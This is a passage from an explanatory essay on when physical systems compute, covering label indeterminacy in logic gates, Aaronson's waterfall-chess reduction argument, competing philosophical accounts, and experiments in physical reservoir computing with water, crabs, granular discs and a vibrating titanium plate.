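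This may not exclude the rock, though. If we replaced a block tapped hard and then softly with an exact copy of one tapped softly and then hard, the designer would already have listed the copy's next sound in the right group. No one would notice the swap until the list ran out.

Swapping parts is a harder test. If we joined the left half of one cracked block to the right half of another, no sequence of coins could have produced the resulting pattern of cracks, and the block's sounds would not be on the list. An ordinary machine would still give the right change if we replaced the lever that holds the total with another in the same position. The test must allow for some wear, however. Schiller compares an ageing system to a jigsaw puzzle that slowly gets wet. If all the pieces swell together they still fit, but a swollen piece may not fit among dry ones.

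The designer could replace the long list with a layer that adds up the coins and remembers the total. The machine would then work for any number of coins, but the layer would do all the calculation, and removing the rock would not affect the sales.

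## How much of a computation lies in the encoding

Every computer needs rules for encoding symbols as physical states and decoding the result. In the vending machine made from a rock, the decoding rule was a list of sounds so long that it left little of the computation to the rock. A pocket calculator has simple encoding and decoding rules, and its circuits do most of the computation. But even a simple rule can change which function a device computes.

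### Swapping the labels

In the billiard-ball interaction gate, a ball reaches the point (1, 5) only if balls started at both (0, 2) and (2, 0). If we read a ball as 1 and no ball as 0, the output at that point is therefore the AND of the two inputs.

Suppose the reader instead takes a ball as 0 and no ball as 1, for both inputs and outputs:

| Ball at (0, 2) | Ball at (2, 0) | Ball at (1, 5) | Reading with ball = 1 | Reading with no ball = 1 |
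|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| no | yes | no | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| yes | no | no | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If a ball stands for 1 and its absence for 0, the gate computes AND. Swapping the two values makes it an OR gate, though every ball moves exactly as before. An empty patch of table then represents 1 OR 1 = 1 instead of 0 AND 0 = 0. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation.

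Swapping 0 and 1 in both the inputs and the outputs changes the function of twelve of the sixteen possible gates with two inputs and one output. The other four, which only copy or invert one of their inputs, are unaffected, as are some larger devices. For example, a circuit that adds three binary digits still adds them, because the swap turns a total of *k* into 3 − *k* in both the inputs and the output.

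The reader could also choose the labels separately for each line. The collision can then give eight of the sixteen functions, but never exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The output column for AND contains a single 1. Relabelling an input only reorders the rows, and relabelling the output changes the number of 1s from one to three. The column therefore always has an odd number of 1s and can't match exclusive-or, which has two. Choosing labels thus allows much less freedom than Putnam's method, which assigned every automaton without inputs to the rock.

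### Taps that add

The tapped block leaves more to the reader. Suppose two people tap it with equal force at the same moment, and the vibrations add linearly, so that two taps move the far face twice as far as one. If we measure loudness in taps, the detector at the far face receives 0, 1 or 2. It outputs 1 if the loudness is above a threshold:

| Who taps | Loudness | Threshold of 1.5 | Threshold of 0.5 | Exclusive-or |
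|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 1.5 gives AND, and a threshold of 0.5 gives OR. No single threshold gives exclusive-or, because a detector that responds to one tap will also respond to two. A detector with both thresholds gives exclusive-or if it outputs 1 only when the loudness is between them.

Changing the encoding would work too. If the second person pulls on the face as hard as the first pushes, the two vibrations cancel. A detector that responds to movement in either direction then gives exclusive-or with a threshold of 0.5. The granite adds two vibrations in all of these arrangements, and the people who design the taps and the detector decide which logical function comes out.

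The detector for the billiard-ball gate only has to register whether a ball is present, and the same kind of detector works at every output. The logic comes from the collision, since no ball would reach (1, 5) if the balls passed through each other. Vibrations in granite do pass through each other, so their loudness just adds up and the detector has to supply the logic.

### Deciding which function it is

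*Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst, 2016) discusses the philosopher Mark Sprevak's electrical version of the label problem. A gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 volts stands for 1, and an OR gate if 5 volts stands for 0. Sprevak concluded that we can't say what a device computes until we know what its states represent.

*The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022) argues for a similar view, starting from objects that implement several automata at once. One of Shagrir's examples shows how an object's surroundings could determine which computation it performs. As Egan describes it in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, a system sits between two sensors and a mechanical arm, and in one scenario the arm moves if one or both sensors are stimulated.

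Suppose a system takes input from two sensors, controls an arm, and outputs a high voltage whenever at least one input is high. If the sensors send a high voltage when stimulated and the arm moves when it receives one, the system acts as an OR gate. If they are replaced with sensors that send a low voltage when stimulated and an arm that moves when it receives a low voltage, the same system acts as an AND gate, because the arm moves only if both sensors are stimulated.

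Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, holds that what a state represents is only a gloss that we add to a computational explanation. Shagrir's example is a problem for this view because, if representation settles which function the system computes, the function is partly a gloss too. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir says that Egan has yet to explain how to deal with such cases.

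Dewhurst tries to identify computations without any labels. Sprevak's gate differs from one that outputs 0 volts only if both inputs are 0 volts. Either could serve as an AND gate under a suitable labelling, but given one input of 5 volts and one of 0, Sprevak's gate outputs 0 volts and the other outputs 5. For Dewhurst, this difference in behaviour is enough to identify the computation, and people add the descriptions "AND" and "OR" afterwards.

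The block's two thresholds give these two gates. By Dewhurst's standard, a block with a threshold of 1.5 does a different computation from one with a threshold of 0.5, but the billiard-ball gate does the same computation whatever its labels.

Dewhurst acknowledges a drawback of this view. Two adding circuits would do different computations if one responded to three ranges of voltage and the other to two, even if people used both to add the same numbers. And since no two devices are physically identical, perhaps no two do the same computation. Dewhurst considers accepting this conclusion, or counting only the differences that experts treat as relevant. Another suggestion is that only the properties that the device's own parts can detect are relevant.

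Even so, an AND gate made from water pipes would not match an electrical one, because pressures are not voltages. We could avoid this by treating two devices as equivalent whenever renaming the states of one gives the table of the other. But swapping 0 and 5 volts turns Sprevak's gate into its mirror image, so we could no longer distinguish the block's two thresholds.

The article *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* identifies a computation by the function the device serves. That function may depend on the device's surroundings, but the device's states don't have to represent anything. If the block's detector opens a door when both people tap, that is a good practical reason to call the apparatus an AND gate. A gate on a shelf has no such surroundings, and its table of voltages may be all there is to know about it.

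### A waterfall that plays chess

One speaker in *What's the difference between a computer and a rock?* asks whether the weather is a computer, since it has enough states to match any finite machine. The dialogue took this idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who in 2011 discussed the claim that a waterfall can play chess.

The claim depends on a choice of labels. Take *n* possible starting states of the waterfall, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. If the laws of physics are reversible, these lead to *n* different final states, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. Let *σ* be any rule that shuffles the numbers from 1 to *n*. If we label each starting state *s*ᵢ with the number *i* and the final state *t*ᵢ with the number *σ*(*i*), the waterfall takes *i* to *σ*(*i*) for every number from 1 to *n*.

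The numbers can stand for anything, so *i* can be a chess position and *σ*(*i*) the same position with a good move written beside it. Unlike Putnam's labels, which covered only what the rock actually did, these cover every starting state on the list, so Chalmers's objection about unused transitions doesn't refute the waterfall example.

Aaronson's reply is to consider how someone would use the waterfall to choose a move:

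1. Turn the chess position into a starting state of the waterfall.
2. Let the water fall.
3. Work out a good move from the final state.

Computer scientists call this a reduction, a way to solve one problem with the help of something that solves another. A useful reduction needs an efficient method for steps 1 and 3. Aaronson expects that any such method would have to solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without it and needs about as much time and memory.

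This is a conjecture, and proving it would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. But it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what the water means. It also explains what is wrong with the labels, which exist on paper but don't help a player who doesn't already know the moves.

The way a problem is stated can also contain its answer. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard if the number is written in ordinary digits, but trivial if it is given as a list of its prime factors. So to describe a problem properly, we have to say what form the input and output take, and that form must not already contain the solution.

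Complexity theorists ran into the same difficulty when they looked for the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One could call a problem "complete" for P if every other problem in P reduces to it. But if the reduction can use as many steps as any problem in P needs, it can solve the original problem by itself, so every problem in P would be complete.

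Theorists therefore limit the reduction, often to an amount of working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They believe, but have not proved, that this is too little memory to solve every problem in P. Aaronson similarly recommends that anyone who says a waterfall's motion is equivalent to a game of chess should do the encoding and decoding with too few computational resources to play chess or simulate a waterfall.

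The test works only for problems that come in many sizes. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take around 10⁶⁰ steps, but that is still a fixed number, so strictly speaking the theory applies only to chess generalized to boards of every size. A two-input AND gate has only four cases, and working out its output is no harder than encoding its inputs. A single gate therefore contributes very little beyond the encoding, whether it is made of silicon, billiard balls or granite.

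In a large billiard-ball circuit, encoding and decoding do very little of the computation. The operator encodes the input by launching one ball for each 1, and decodes the output by checking each output line for a ball. Both steps handle one digit at a time, so neither can compute even the AND of two digits, and the collisions have to do all the combining. Someone must also work out where to put the mirrors, but the same arrangement then works for every input of a given length. This assumes that the balls stay on their paths.

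Suppose a hundred people each either tap the granite block or don't, all at the same moment and with the same force. The loudness then indicates the number of taps, so a detector with a threshold of 50.5 taps can show whether a majority tapped by making one comparison. Without the block, someone would have to add up a hundred digits. The block therefore contributes more to this computation than the waterfall does to chess, because it does the addition.

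For other questions, the detector has to do more of the computation. To determine whether the number of taps is odd, it would have to distinguish 101 levels of loudness and identify which ones correspond to odd numbers. The block that keeps a scratch for each tap does even less of the computation. It only stores the record, and someone who wants to know whether the number of long scratches is odd has to go through all of it.

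### A square with four corners

In *When does a physical system compute?* (2014), Horsman, Stepney and colleagues also look at how people use a device, but they compare computing with doing an experiment. Their account, abstraction/representation theory, uses a square diagram.

The bottom left corner of the square is a physical state of the device, and the bottom right corner is its state after it has run. Above each is an abstract description of that state, such as a string of digits. The bottom edge is the physical process and the top edge is the calculation. The vertical edges are the representation, which links each physical state to its description. The square "commutes" if both routes from the bottom left corner to the top right give the same answer. In practice, the answers only need to agree within some margin of error.

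A physicist testing a theory follows both routes and compares the results. Once the theory is reliable, they can predict the result by going up the left side and along the top, without running the physical process. Someone using a computer starts at the top left and goes down, along the bottom and up the right side. To add 01 and 10, the user encodes the numbers as voltages, lets the circuit run and decodes the final voltages as 11. Horsman and colleagues define physical computing as "the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract evolution".

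The requirement that a computer be used to "predict" a result excludes Putnam's rock. If we need to see the rock's final state before we can decide what it has computed, we have learned nothing from it. According to the paper, people often make this mistake with new kinds of computer. They measure a stone or a soap bubble before and after it changes, then pick a calculation and a representation that fit. A real computer needs a representation fixed in advance and a theory good enough for the user to trust answers that nobody has checked.

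The same requirement separates computing from merely obeying physical laws. Fredkin and Toffoli said that any set of bodies computes its own future state. Horsman and colleagues deny that every object simulates itself, because a simulation requires someone to encode a problem in the object and decode an answer from it. A pendulum can simulate how it would swing under different gravity, but only if someone scales the numbers at the beginning and end.

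Decoding doesn't have to be the reverse of encoding. In some logic gates that use nuclear magnetic resonance, for example, the phases and delays of radio pulses represent the inputs, and the strength of a signal represents the output. On one account, a different decoding can also make the same physical process a different computation. On that account, the billiard-ball gate computes AND for one user and OR for another, and the gate by itself computes neither.

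### Something has to do the encoding

Horsman and colleagues conclude that a computation needs a "computational entity", something that encodes the data and decodes the result. One objection is that whether a calculator computes would then depend on whether someone is there to use it, even though its circuits do the same thing either way.

One reply is that whether an entity is encoding problems and decoding answers is an objective fact. An observer can watch a student with a calculator and test whether the student is doing this. The student doesn't need to intend to compute, and the entity doesn't need to be human or conscious, so an AI program could use the calculator too. But if a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation, the cat is not using the computer to solve it, because a cat can't encode such a problem.

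A person can be part of the process without being the computational entity. The first "computers" were groups of people who did small repetitive calculations, often without knowing the larger problem. The scientists who set the problem did the encoding, and the people doing the calculations were part of the computer.

The reply shows that computing isn't a matter of opinion, but it still depends on a user. Horsman and colleagues accept this. They compare a computer whose user has left to Egyptian hieroglyphs in the centuries when nobody could read them. The inscriptions had the potential to communicate but didn't. By the same reasoning, a machine that finished a long calculation after its user had gone would not have computed anything, even though it went through every step.

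Many people would find that odd, and it is especially awkward when applied to brains. If a brain computes, something must encode its data and decode its results, and it is unclear what could do so except other parts of the same brain. The theory allows one part of a system to encode for another, but it then needs a way to identify the parts that do this. Dehghani and Caterina object that the theory's idea of representation is too vague to identify them. Since it doesn't restrict the abstract description, they think it risks counting nearly everything as a computer, as Putnam's mappings do.

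The granite block and its detector satisfy the theory if someone uses them to find out whether both people tapped. If nobody does, the taps and sounds are only vibrations. The same applies to the billiard-ball computer, although a real one is unreliable after a few dozen collisions.

The theory doesn't determine how much of the computation the granite performs. We can treat the detector as part of the physical device or as part of the decoding, and the square commutes in both cases. Horsman and colleagues say that the line between the physical device and the mathematical steps around it is a design choice. Aaronson's test is more useful here because it compares the computational resources needed for the decoding with those needed for the whole problem.

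### Matching the information

Anderson and Piccinini (2024), in *The Physical Signature of Computation*, look for a condition for physical computation that doesn't mention a user. Their "robust mapping account" still treats computing as a match between physical and computational states, but restricts which matches count. The main restriction, physical-computational equivalence, is that the physical states, as they change, must carry "neither more nor less information" about the computation than the computational states they match.

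Putnam's rock was in the collection of states *s*₃ only during the third minute, so you can tell from its physical state which step of the run it has reached. The matching computational state, A, occurs at steps 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the physical state carries more information about the run than A does. The scratched block has the same fault, because its scratches record every tap so far, while the computational state records only whether the number of hard taps is odd.

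If two people each tap the granite block half the time, independently, the loudness is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so it carries 1.5 bits about who tapped. The output of an AND gate carries only 0.811 bits. The detector discards the difference, so its output matches the AND gate's exactly, but the sound in the granite does not. This agrees with the earlier finding that the logic is in the detector.

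In the ideal billiard-ball gate, each pattern of balls on the grid matches exactly one pattern of digits, so the two carry the same information. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't change the amount of information, so this equivalence alone can't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR.

The condition also depends on how finely we describe the device. A transistor that has just switched is slightly warmer than one that hasn't, so even for an ordinary computer, a description of every atom would contain more information than the digits do. The computer meets the condition only if we describe it in terms of voltage ranges, which leaves out such traces. Someone who claims that a rock computes could ask to leave out inconvenient details as well, and we would need a reason to refuse.

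Anderson and Piccinini compare the view that everything computes everything to "pansculpturalism", the view that a block of marble is every sculpture someone could carve from it. *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, a commentary on their book, quotes their worry that this would remove the difference between an imagined surface inside the marble and one that someone has chiselled. Similarly, someone could make the granite block part of many different machines by adding cracks, hammers and detectors, but it isn't already all of them.

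A related debate concerns whether an account of computing should describe a device's working parts. Miłkowski has argued that it should, but in his commentary *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out* he writes that the book has made him less optimistic about this approach.

### A droplet that remembers its path

In *Autonomous Physical Computation*, Dehghani (2026) looks for the encoder inside the system. The test case is a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce makes waves that take a while to die away, and the slope of the waves under the droplet pushes it sideways. The waves therefore record the droplet's recent path, and this record steers it.

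In 2016, Stéphane Perrard and colleagues described this system as a "wave-based Turing machine". They shifted the droplet's bounce by half a cycle relative to the waves, which reversed the sideways push. The droplet then went back along its path for a while, reading its own record backwards and erasing it as its new waves cancelled the old ones.

Dehghani grants that the droplet has memory, but requires two further things of an autonomous computer. The first is a way of sorting physical states into abstract ones that the physical process respects. If *F* is the physical process, *G* is the abstract rule and Π is the sorting, then

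Π(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(Π(*x*))

for every physical state *x* in the device's working range. It makes no difference whether we let the device run and then sort the result, or sort first and then apply the rule. This is possible only if states in the same group always go to states that share a group. The groups must also be far enough apart for the uncertainty in the physical state not to mix them up, and small disturbances must not send the device to the wrong group.

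The second requirement is "closure". The device may be able to do several operations, such as bouncing normally or bouncing with the shifted timing. Some physical state inside it, *y*, must select which one comes next:

*x*′ = *F*_C(*y*)(*x*)

where *C*(*y*) is the operation that *y* selects. The droplet fails this test because the experimenters chose when to shift the bounce. It would pass if a sensor measured the energy of the waves and triggered the shift whenever the energy was too high. Dehghani suggests building this "autonomous eraser" as an experiment. Having a camera watch the waves would not count, and neither would a threshold that someone works out later on another computer, because neither would change what the droplet does next.

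Closure removes the need for an outside user, but it is easy to satisfy. The thermostat from the first section meets this condition, since the position of its switch determines whether the room heats or cools. Dehghani says a controller that only alternates between two operations also meets it, and that closure is a condition on autonomy, not on computing power.

The granite block with two people and a detector is not closed, because the people decide when to tap. If we connect the detector to a hammer, so that silence triggers a tap and a sound prevents the next one, the apparatus alternates between sound and silence. It is then an autonomous computer that carries out the two-state machine without inputs. No single part does this alone, since the granite carries the vibration while the detector and hammer select whether a tap follows.

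Dehghani gives the billiard-ball computer as an example of real physical computing and contrasts it with a rock in flight, whose positions an observer merely labels. An ideal billiard-ball computer satisfies the equation because the balls' positions on the grid always determine their next positions. It can also be closed, so that the control ball of a Fredkin gate, which determines whether the other two signals swap places, comes from another gate instead of an operator.

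A real billiard-ball computer could meet these conditions for only a fairly small number of collisions before growing errors sent the balls off their paths. Dehghani allows such limits as long as someone states them.

The scratched block has the opposite problem, because it meets the first requirement too easily. Sorting its records by whether the number of scratches is odd or even works until the granite runs out of room, but someone still has to count the scratches to tell which group a record belongs to. Dehghani's equation doesn't limit how much work the sorting takes, so the equation also needs something like Aaronson's test.

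Whether the selection comes from inside the system also depends on where we draw the boundary. If an experimenter watches the waves and decides when to shift the bounce, the droplet and its bath alone are not a closed system. Counting the experimenter as part of the system makes it closed without changing anything that happens in the laboratory.

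## Computing with water, crabs, grains and vibrating plates

The most direct way to find out how much of a computation a material performs is to remove it and test what the rest of the apparatus can still do. Aaronson could only conjecture that a chess program would play just as well without its waterfall, but researchers who compute with real water or metal can run this test.

### Ripples in a tank

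In 2003, Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka of the University of Sussex used a tank of water to tell recordings of the word "zero" from recordings of the word "one". According to the *List of Physical Visualizations*, the transparent tank hung over an overhead projector, and four LEGO motors shook the water. Heil (2021) adds that the projector's light fell on a piece of cardboard, where a camera filmed the ripples, and that a program filtered the video and passed the pixels to a perceptron. A perceptron is one of the simplest classifiers that people can train on examples. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total is above a threshold and another if it isn't.

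The input was the movement of the motors, and the output was the perceptron's answer. Fernando and Sojakka trained only the perceptron's weights. Researchers call this approach reservoir computing, and the untrained part, here the water, is the reservoir.

Instruments take *n* measurements of the reservoir's state, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and the readout combines them:

*y* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

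To train the readout, researchers run inputs with known answers through the reservoir and find the weights that bring *y* closest to those answers. This can take a single step of matrix algebra, according to the review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2025). Heil explains that this was attractive in the early 2000s because researchers struggled to train neural networks whose parts feed back into each other, and reservoir computing doesn't require training those connections.

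Momeni and colleagues say that any physical system can be a reservoir if it is nonlinear and has enough dimensions, meaning enough independent ways to respond. Exclusive-or, which Fernando and Sojakka tried first, shows why a purely linear system isn't enough. Suppose two motors running together change every measurement by the sum of the changes they cause separately. The readout's total then has the same property, so

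*y*(0, 0) + *y*(1, 1) = *y*(0, 1) + *y*(1, 0)

For exclusive-or, both terms on the right must be above the threshold and neither term on the left can be. The two sums then can't be equal, so no choice of weights works.

With one nonlinear measurement, the granite block can be used to compute exclusive-or, even though the granite only adds vibrations together. Suppose *s* people tap the block at once, and instruments record both the size of the vibration, *s*, and its energy, which is proportional to *s*². A readout of 2*s* − *s*² then gives 0 for no taps, 1 for one tap and 0 for two.

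The tank solved exclusive-or too, so some part of the setup was nonlinear. It may have been the water, because large waves don't simply add up, or the way the curved surface bent the light, or the filter on the video. Fernando and Sojakka acknowledged that 700 extra dimensions were far more than such a small problem needed. The number of useful dimensions was probably smaller, since neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together.

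A perceptron is a good choice of readout for this kind of test because it can't compute exclusive-or by itself. *Liquid Computing*, an earlier student project by Goldenholz, simulated the waves from a rock thrown into water but read them with a three-layer neural network. Such a network can compute nonlinear functions by itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the water did the computation.

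For the speech test, Fernando and Sojakka used 20 recordings of each word by one speaker and turned the sounds into motor frequencies. The perceptron classified about 99 percent of the recordings correctly from the ripples, and 75 percent from the raw input without the water. Heil gives both figures as training accuracy, measured on the same examples that set the weights. A readout with hundreds of weights can often fit 40 examples even if the labels are random.

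Godfrey-Smith's imaginary bucket could sell Coke because its designer had listed every splash beforehand. The Sussex tank would do something more useful if weights trained on some recordings also worked on new ones. This requires recordings of "zero" to make similar ripples, which must differ more from the ripples for "one" than from each other.

The water also supplies memory. Ripples from the start of a word are still on the surface when the end of the word arrives, so a single frame of video contains information about several moments. The ripples then die away, leaving the tank ready for the next word. The scratched granite block's memory never faded, so each tap struck the block in a different condition. The block would make a poor reservoir because the same word would produce a different response each time.

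In The Conversation, researchers describe a later computer that uses running water. A pump varies the flow to create solitary waves, which move faster and last longer than waves in a bucket. The researchers say it did well in benchmark tests of remembering inputs and forecasting, sometimes better than a high-performance digital computer, but they call it a small proof of concept. In *Achieving liquid processors by colloidal suspensions for reservoir computing*, Fortulan (2024) turned to liquids with tiny particles suspended in them.

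### A gate made of crabs

Billiard balls make poor signals because their errors double at every collision. In *Robust Soldier Crab Ball Gate* (2012), Gunji, Nishiyama and Adamatzky replaced each ball with a swarm of soldier crabs, which live in lagoons on the Japanese island of Iriomote. The crabs in a swarm constantly change places, but the swarm stays together. Gunji and colleagues hoped this would make the swarm less sensitive to disturbances.

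The crab AND gate is a set of corridors with two entrances, *x* and *y*, and three exits. A swarm that starts alone should follow its wall to one of the side exits, which stand for "*x* and not-*y*" and "not-*x* and *y*". If two swarms start together, they should meet, merge and leave by the middle exit, which stands for "*x* and *y*", whereas billiard balls bounce apart. The experimenters built the corridors from acrylic with a cork floor. They didn't train the crabs, but got them moving by raising an orange plate, since the crabs' main predators are birds and they run from shadows.

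In a simulation without outside noise, the AND and OR gates worked every time. Each simulated crab had up to 20 possible moves and preferred places where its possible moves overlapped with its neighbours'. When Gunji and colleagues added noise to the crabs' headings, the success rate of the AND gate fell only slightly, but it fell rapidly when each crab had just one possible move.

The real crabs were less reliable. Over 21 trials with 40 crabs each, the AND gate gave the right answer 81 percent of the time for a swarm at *x* alone, 76 percent for a swarm at *y* alone, and 52 percent for both. The average is about 70 percent, while a box that always output 0 would get two of these three cases right, or 67 percent. If both swarms are present half the time and a single swarm is present the other half, equally often at either entrance, the output carries only about 0.08 bits about whether both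 are there. The tapped block's report carried 0.92 bits about the strength of a tap.

The scoring rule makes these figures harder to interpret. Gunji and colleagues compared the numbers of crabs at the two side exits and scored the output as 0 if the numbers differed by more than four, and as 1 otherwise. The rule leaves out the middle exit, where two merged swarms are supposed to go. With no crabs at all, the two side exits are tied at zero and the rule gives 1, although 0 AND 0 is 0. The noise tests in the simulation avoided this problem by counting the crabs at the middle exit.

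The encoding is also a problem, because the size of each swarm depended on both inputs. A lone swarm had 40 crabs, but when both inputs were 1, each swarm had 20. Whoever prepared the swarm at *x* therefore had to know whether there would be one at *y*. In a larger circuit, the two swarms would come from different gates, and nothing could adjust their sizes in this way.

Errors would also build up in such a circuit. If each gate in a chain of ten were independently right 80 percent of the time, all ten would be right only about 11 percent of the time. Gunji and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and expect the crabs to do better in a more comfortable room.

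### Grains that vibrate at two frequencies

In *Universal Mechanical Polycomputation in Granular Matter* (2023), Parsa, Witthaus and colleagues studied something closer to a rock with input and output channels, though only in a computer simulation. The material is a flat bed of 30 discs that push on each other when they touch. Two discs are inputs, and shaking one from side to side means 1 while leaving it alone means 0. A third disc is the output, which counts as 1 if it vibrates strongly and 0 if it barely moves.

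The goal was a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. But a NAND gate has to output 1 when both inputs are still, and a passive block can't vibrate unless something shakes it. A fourth disc therefore shakes constantly to supply the power.

An evolutionary algorithm tuned the material. It started with 50 random designs and ran for 500 generations, making small random changes to the stiffness of the discs and the positions of the inputs, and favouring the designs that worked best. It scored each design by its worst error:

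error = max(|1 − *G*₀₀|, |1 − *G*₀₁|, |1 − *G*₁₀|, |*G*₁₁|)

*G*₀₁ is the strength of the output relative to the inputs when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, and the other *G* terms are defined the same way. A perfect gate has an error of 0, and the algorithm got the error down to about 0.1. Parsa writes in a competition entry that the best designs have no obvious pattern in common, and that finding such a design without a computer would be difficult if not impossible.

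It may seem that the material must be nonlinear to act as a NAND gate. But vibrations that simply add up are enough if the readout measures their strength and ignores their timing. Suppose the power source and the two inputs each produce a vibration of strength 1 at the output, all at the same frequency but a third of a cycle apart:

| First input | Second input | Vibrations that reach the output | Combined strength |
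|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | source | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | source and second input | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | source and first input | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | all three | 0 |

Any two of these vibrations add up to one of the same strength, and all three cancel out, so a granite block with three well-placed shakers could act as a NAND gate. This arrangement is idealised and isn't one of the evolved designs, but Parsa and colleagues also explain their material's behaviour as a superposition of vibrations.

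Such gates are hard to connect together because an output of 1 can peak at three different times, depending on which inputs are on. The next gate needs its inputs to arrive a third of a cycle apart, so it would give wrong outputs unless something corrected the timing.

Vibrations that simply add up are also useful because different frequencies don't interfere with each other. Parsa and colleagues evolved a bed in which the same disc acts as a NAND gate at 10 and 20 cycles per second at once. Parsa and others had done this with AND and exclusive-or in an earlier paper. They call it "polycomputing". Shagrir's electrical gate also computed two functions, but by grouping the same voltages in two ways. In the bed of discs, each frequency has its own inputs and output, so people could give the two gates different data at the same time.

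A readout that measures only one frequency also excludes most of the noise at other frequencies. In a test of one evolved gate, NAND still worked with random noise up to about a hundred times as powerful as the signal.

The choice of output disc matters too. In each of the five best single-gate designs, some other disc was a better NAND gate than the one Parsa and colleagues had chosen. One design also showed weaker signs of the same function at about 7, 18 and 35 cycles per second, although nobody had selected for them. A search through enough discs and frequencies might therefore turn up a rough gate in an untuned bed. A bed with random stiffnesses, searched just as thoroughly for a good output, would be a more informative control than removing all the discs, since without discs nothing reaches the output.

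The simulation leaves out friction and treats every grain as a perfect disc. Parsa and colleagues are developing real grains of silicone rubber, each with a metal core that a small heater can melt to change the grain's stiffness. They describe building a material that computes this way as a future challenge.

### A plate that sorts handwritten digits

Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022) used a real vibrating solid in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*. They attached a titanium plate, 3.2 centimetres square and 1 millimetre thick, to the moving coil of a loudspeaker and recorded the plate with a microphone. They removed the speaker's diaphragm so that the sound came only from the plate. This setup differs from the tapped block only in the object's size and material and in using a coil instead of a hammer.

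The task was to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which a computer turns into a sequence of 784 numbers. Before sending the numbers to the plate as forces, the computer rescales each one:

*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is the brightness of a pixel, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are numbers that training can change. The recorded sound then becomes the next *y*, and the process repeats with new values of *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, for three passes through the plate in all. The final output indicates the digit. Training changes the numbers in the computer, while the plate stays the same.

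Engineers usually train neural networks by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error. This calculation needs a mathematical description of every step, and a piece of titanium doesn't come with one. Wright and colleagues' method, physics-aware training, combines the real plate with a digital model of it:

1. Send an image through the real plate and record the output.
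2. Compare the output with the correct answer.
3. Use the digital model to estimate which way to change each *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ.
4. Make a small change and repeat with another image.

The model doesn't have to be exact, because the real plate always shows how large the error is. In principle, the estimated change only has to point more towards the right direction than away from it.

Wright and colleagues also tested this method on a system that classified spoken vowels by passing laser pulses through a crystal. The digital model of the crystal was typically wrong by only 1 or 2 percent. But when they trained the system entirely on the model and then ran it on the real crystal, its accuracy reached at most about 40 percent, because small errors built up from one pass to the next. When they included the crystal in the training, accuracy reached 93 percent.

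The plate classified 87 percent of the digits correctly. Wright and colleagues then replaced it with a step that passed every number on unchanged, and retrained the rescaling. Accuracy fell to 10 percent, the same as guessing among ten digits. This is the clearest of the comparisons because it shows that the computer's rescaling could not have done the task alone.

The plate makes such a difference because recognising a digit requires combining pixels from different parts of the image, and the rescaling treats each pixel separately. The plate keeps ringing for a while after each force, so the sound at any moment depends on many earlier pixels.

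This only works if the next force arrives before the ringing stops. Momeni and colleagues say more generally that tasks involving memory need inputs at a rate that suits the material's timescales. If someone taps a granite block once a second, it stops vibrating before each new tap, so it can't combine two taps. If the taps came much faster, their vibrations would overlap.

The plate supplies memory but little nonlinearity. Wright and colleagues found that a linear model predicted its output to within about 1 percent. Three successive linear steps are equivalent to one linear step, so extra passes can't make the plate compute anything a linear classifier couldn't. They note that the plate's score is close to that of a linear classifier on an ordinary computer.

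The plate replaces some of the arithmetic. An ordinary linear classifier needs 784 × 10 = 7,840 multiplications to score an image against ten digits, while the rescaling takes about 2,350 for three passes if each pass handles 784 numbers. But the apparatus also needs an amplifier, a microphone and a computer to convert the signals. The comparison shows only that the task needs something to mix the pixels, so a different plate, or a granite block that rang for as long, might have worked as well as the titanium plate.

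An electronic circuit with a transistor reached 93 percent on the same digits. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the circuit's better score to its nonlinearity. The circuit was also much noisier than the plate, with up to 20 percent noise in each output value, and its final answer was averaged over seven networks. A system that combined the laser and crystal with ordinary digital steps reached 97 percent, compared with roughly 90 percent for the digital steps alone.

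### From single gates to larger machines

Researchers have since designed and built more logic gates in vibrating solids. *Uncovering multifunctional mechano-intelligence in and through phononic metastructures harnessing physical reservoir computing* (2023) describes a structure that passes or blocks waves depending on their strength. The one-input gates worked in experiments, but the six basic two-input gates, which used two copies of the structure side by side, were only simulated. They transmitted at least 20 times as much in the "on" state as in the "off" state, and could be switched from one gate to another without redesigning the structure.

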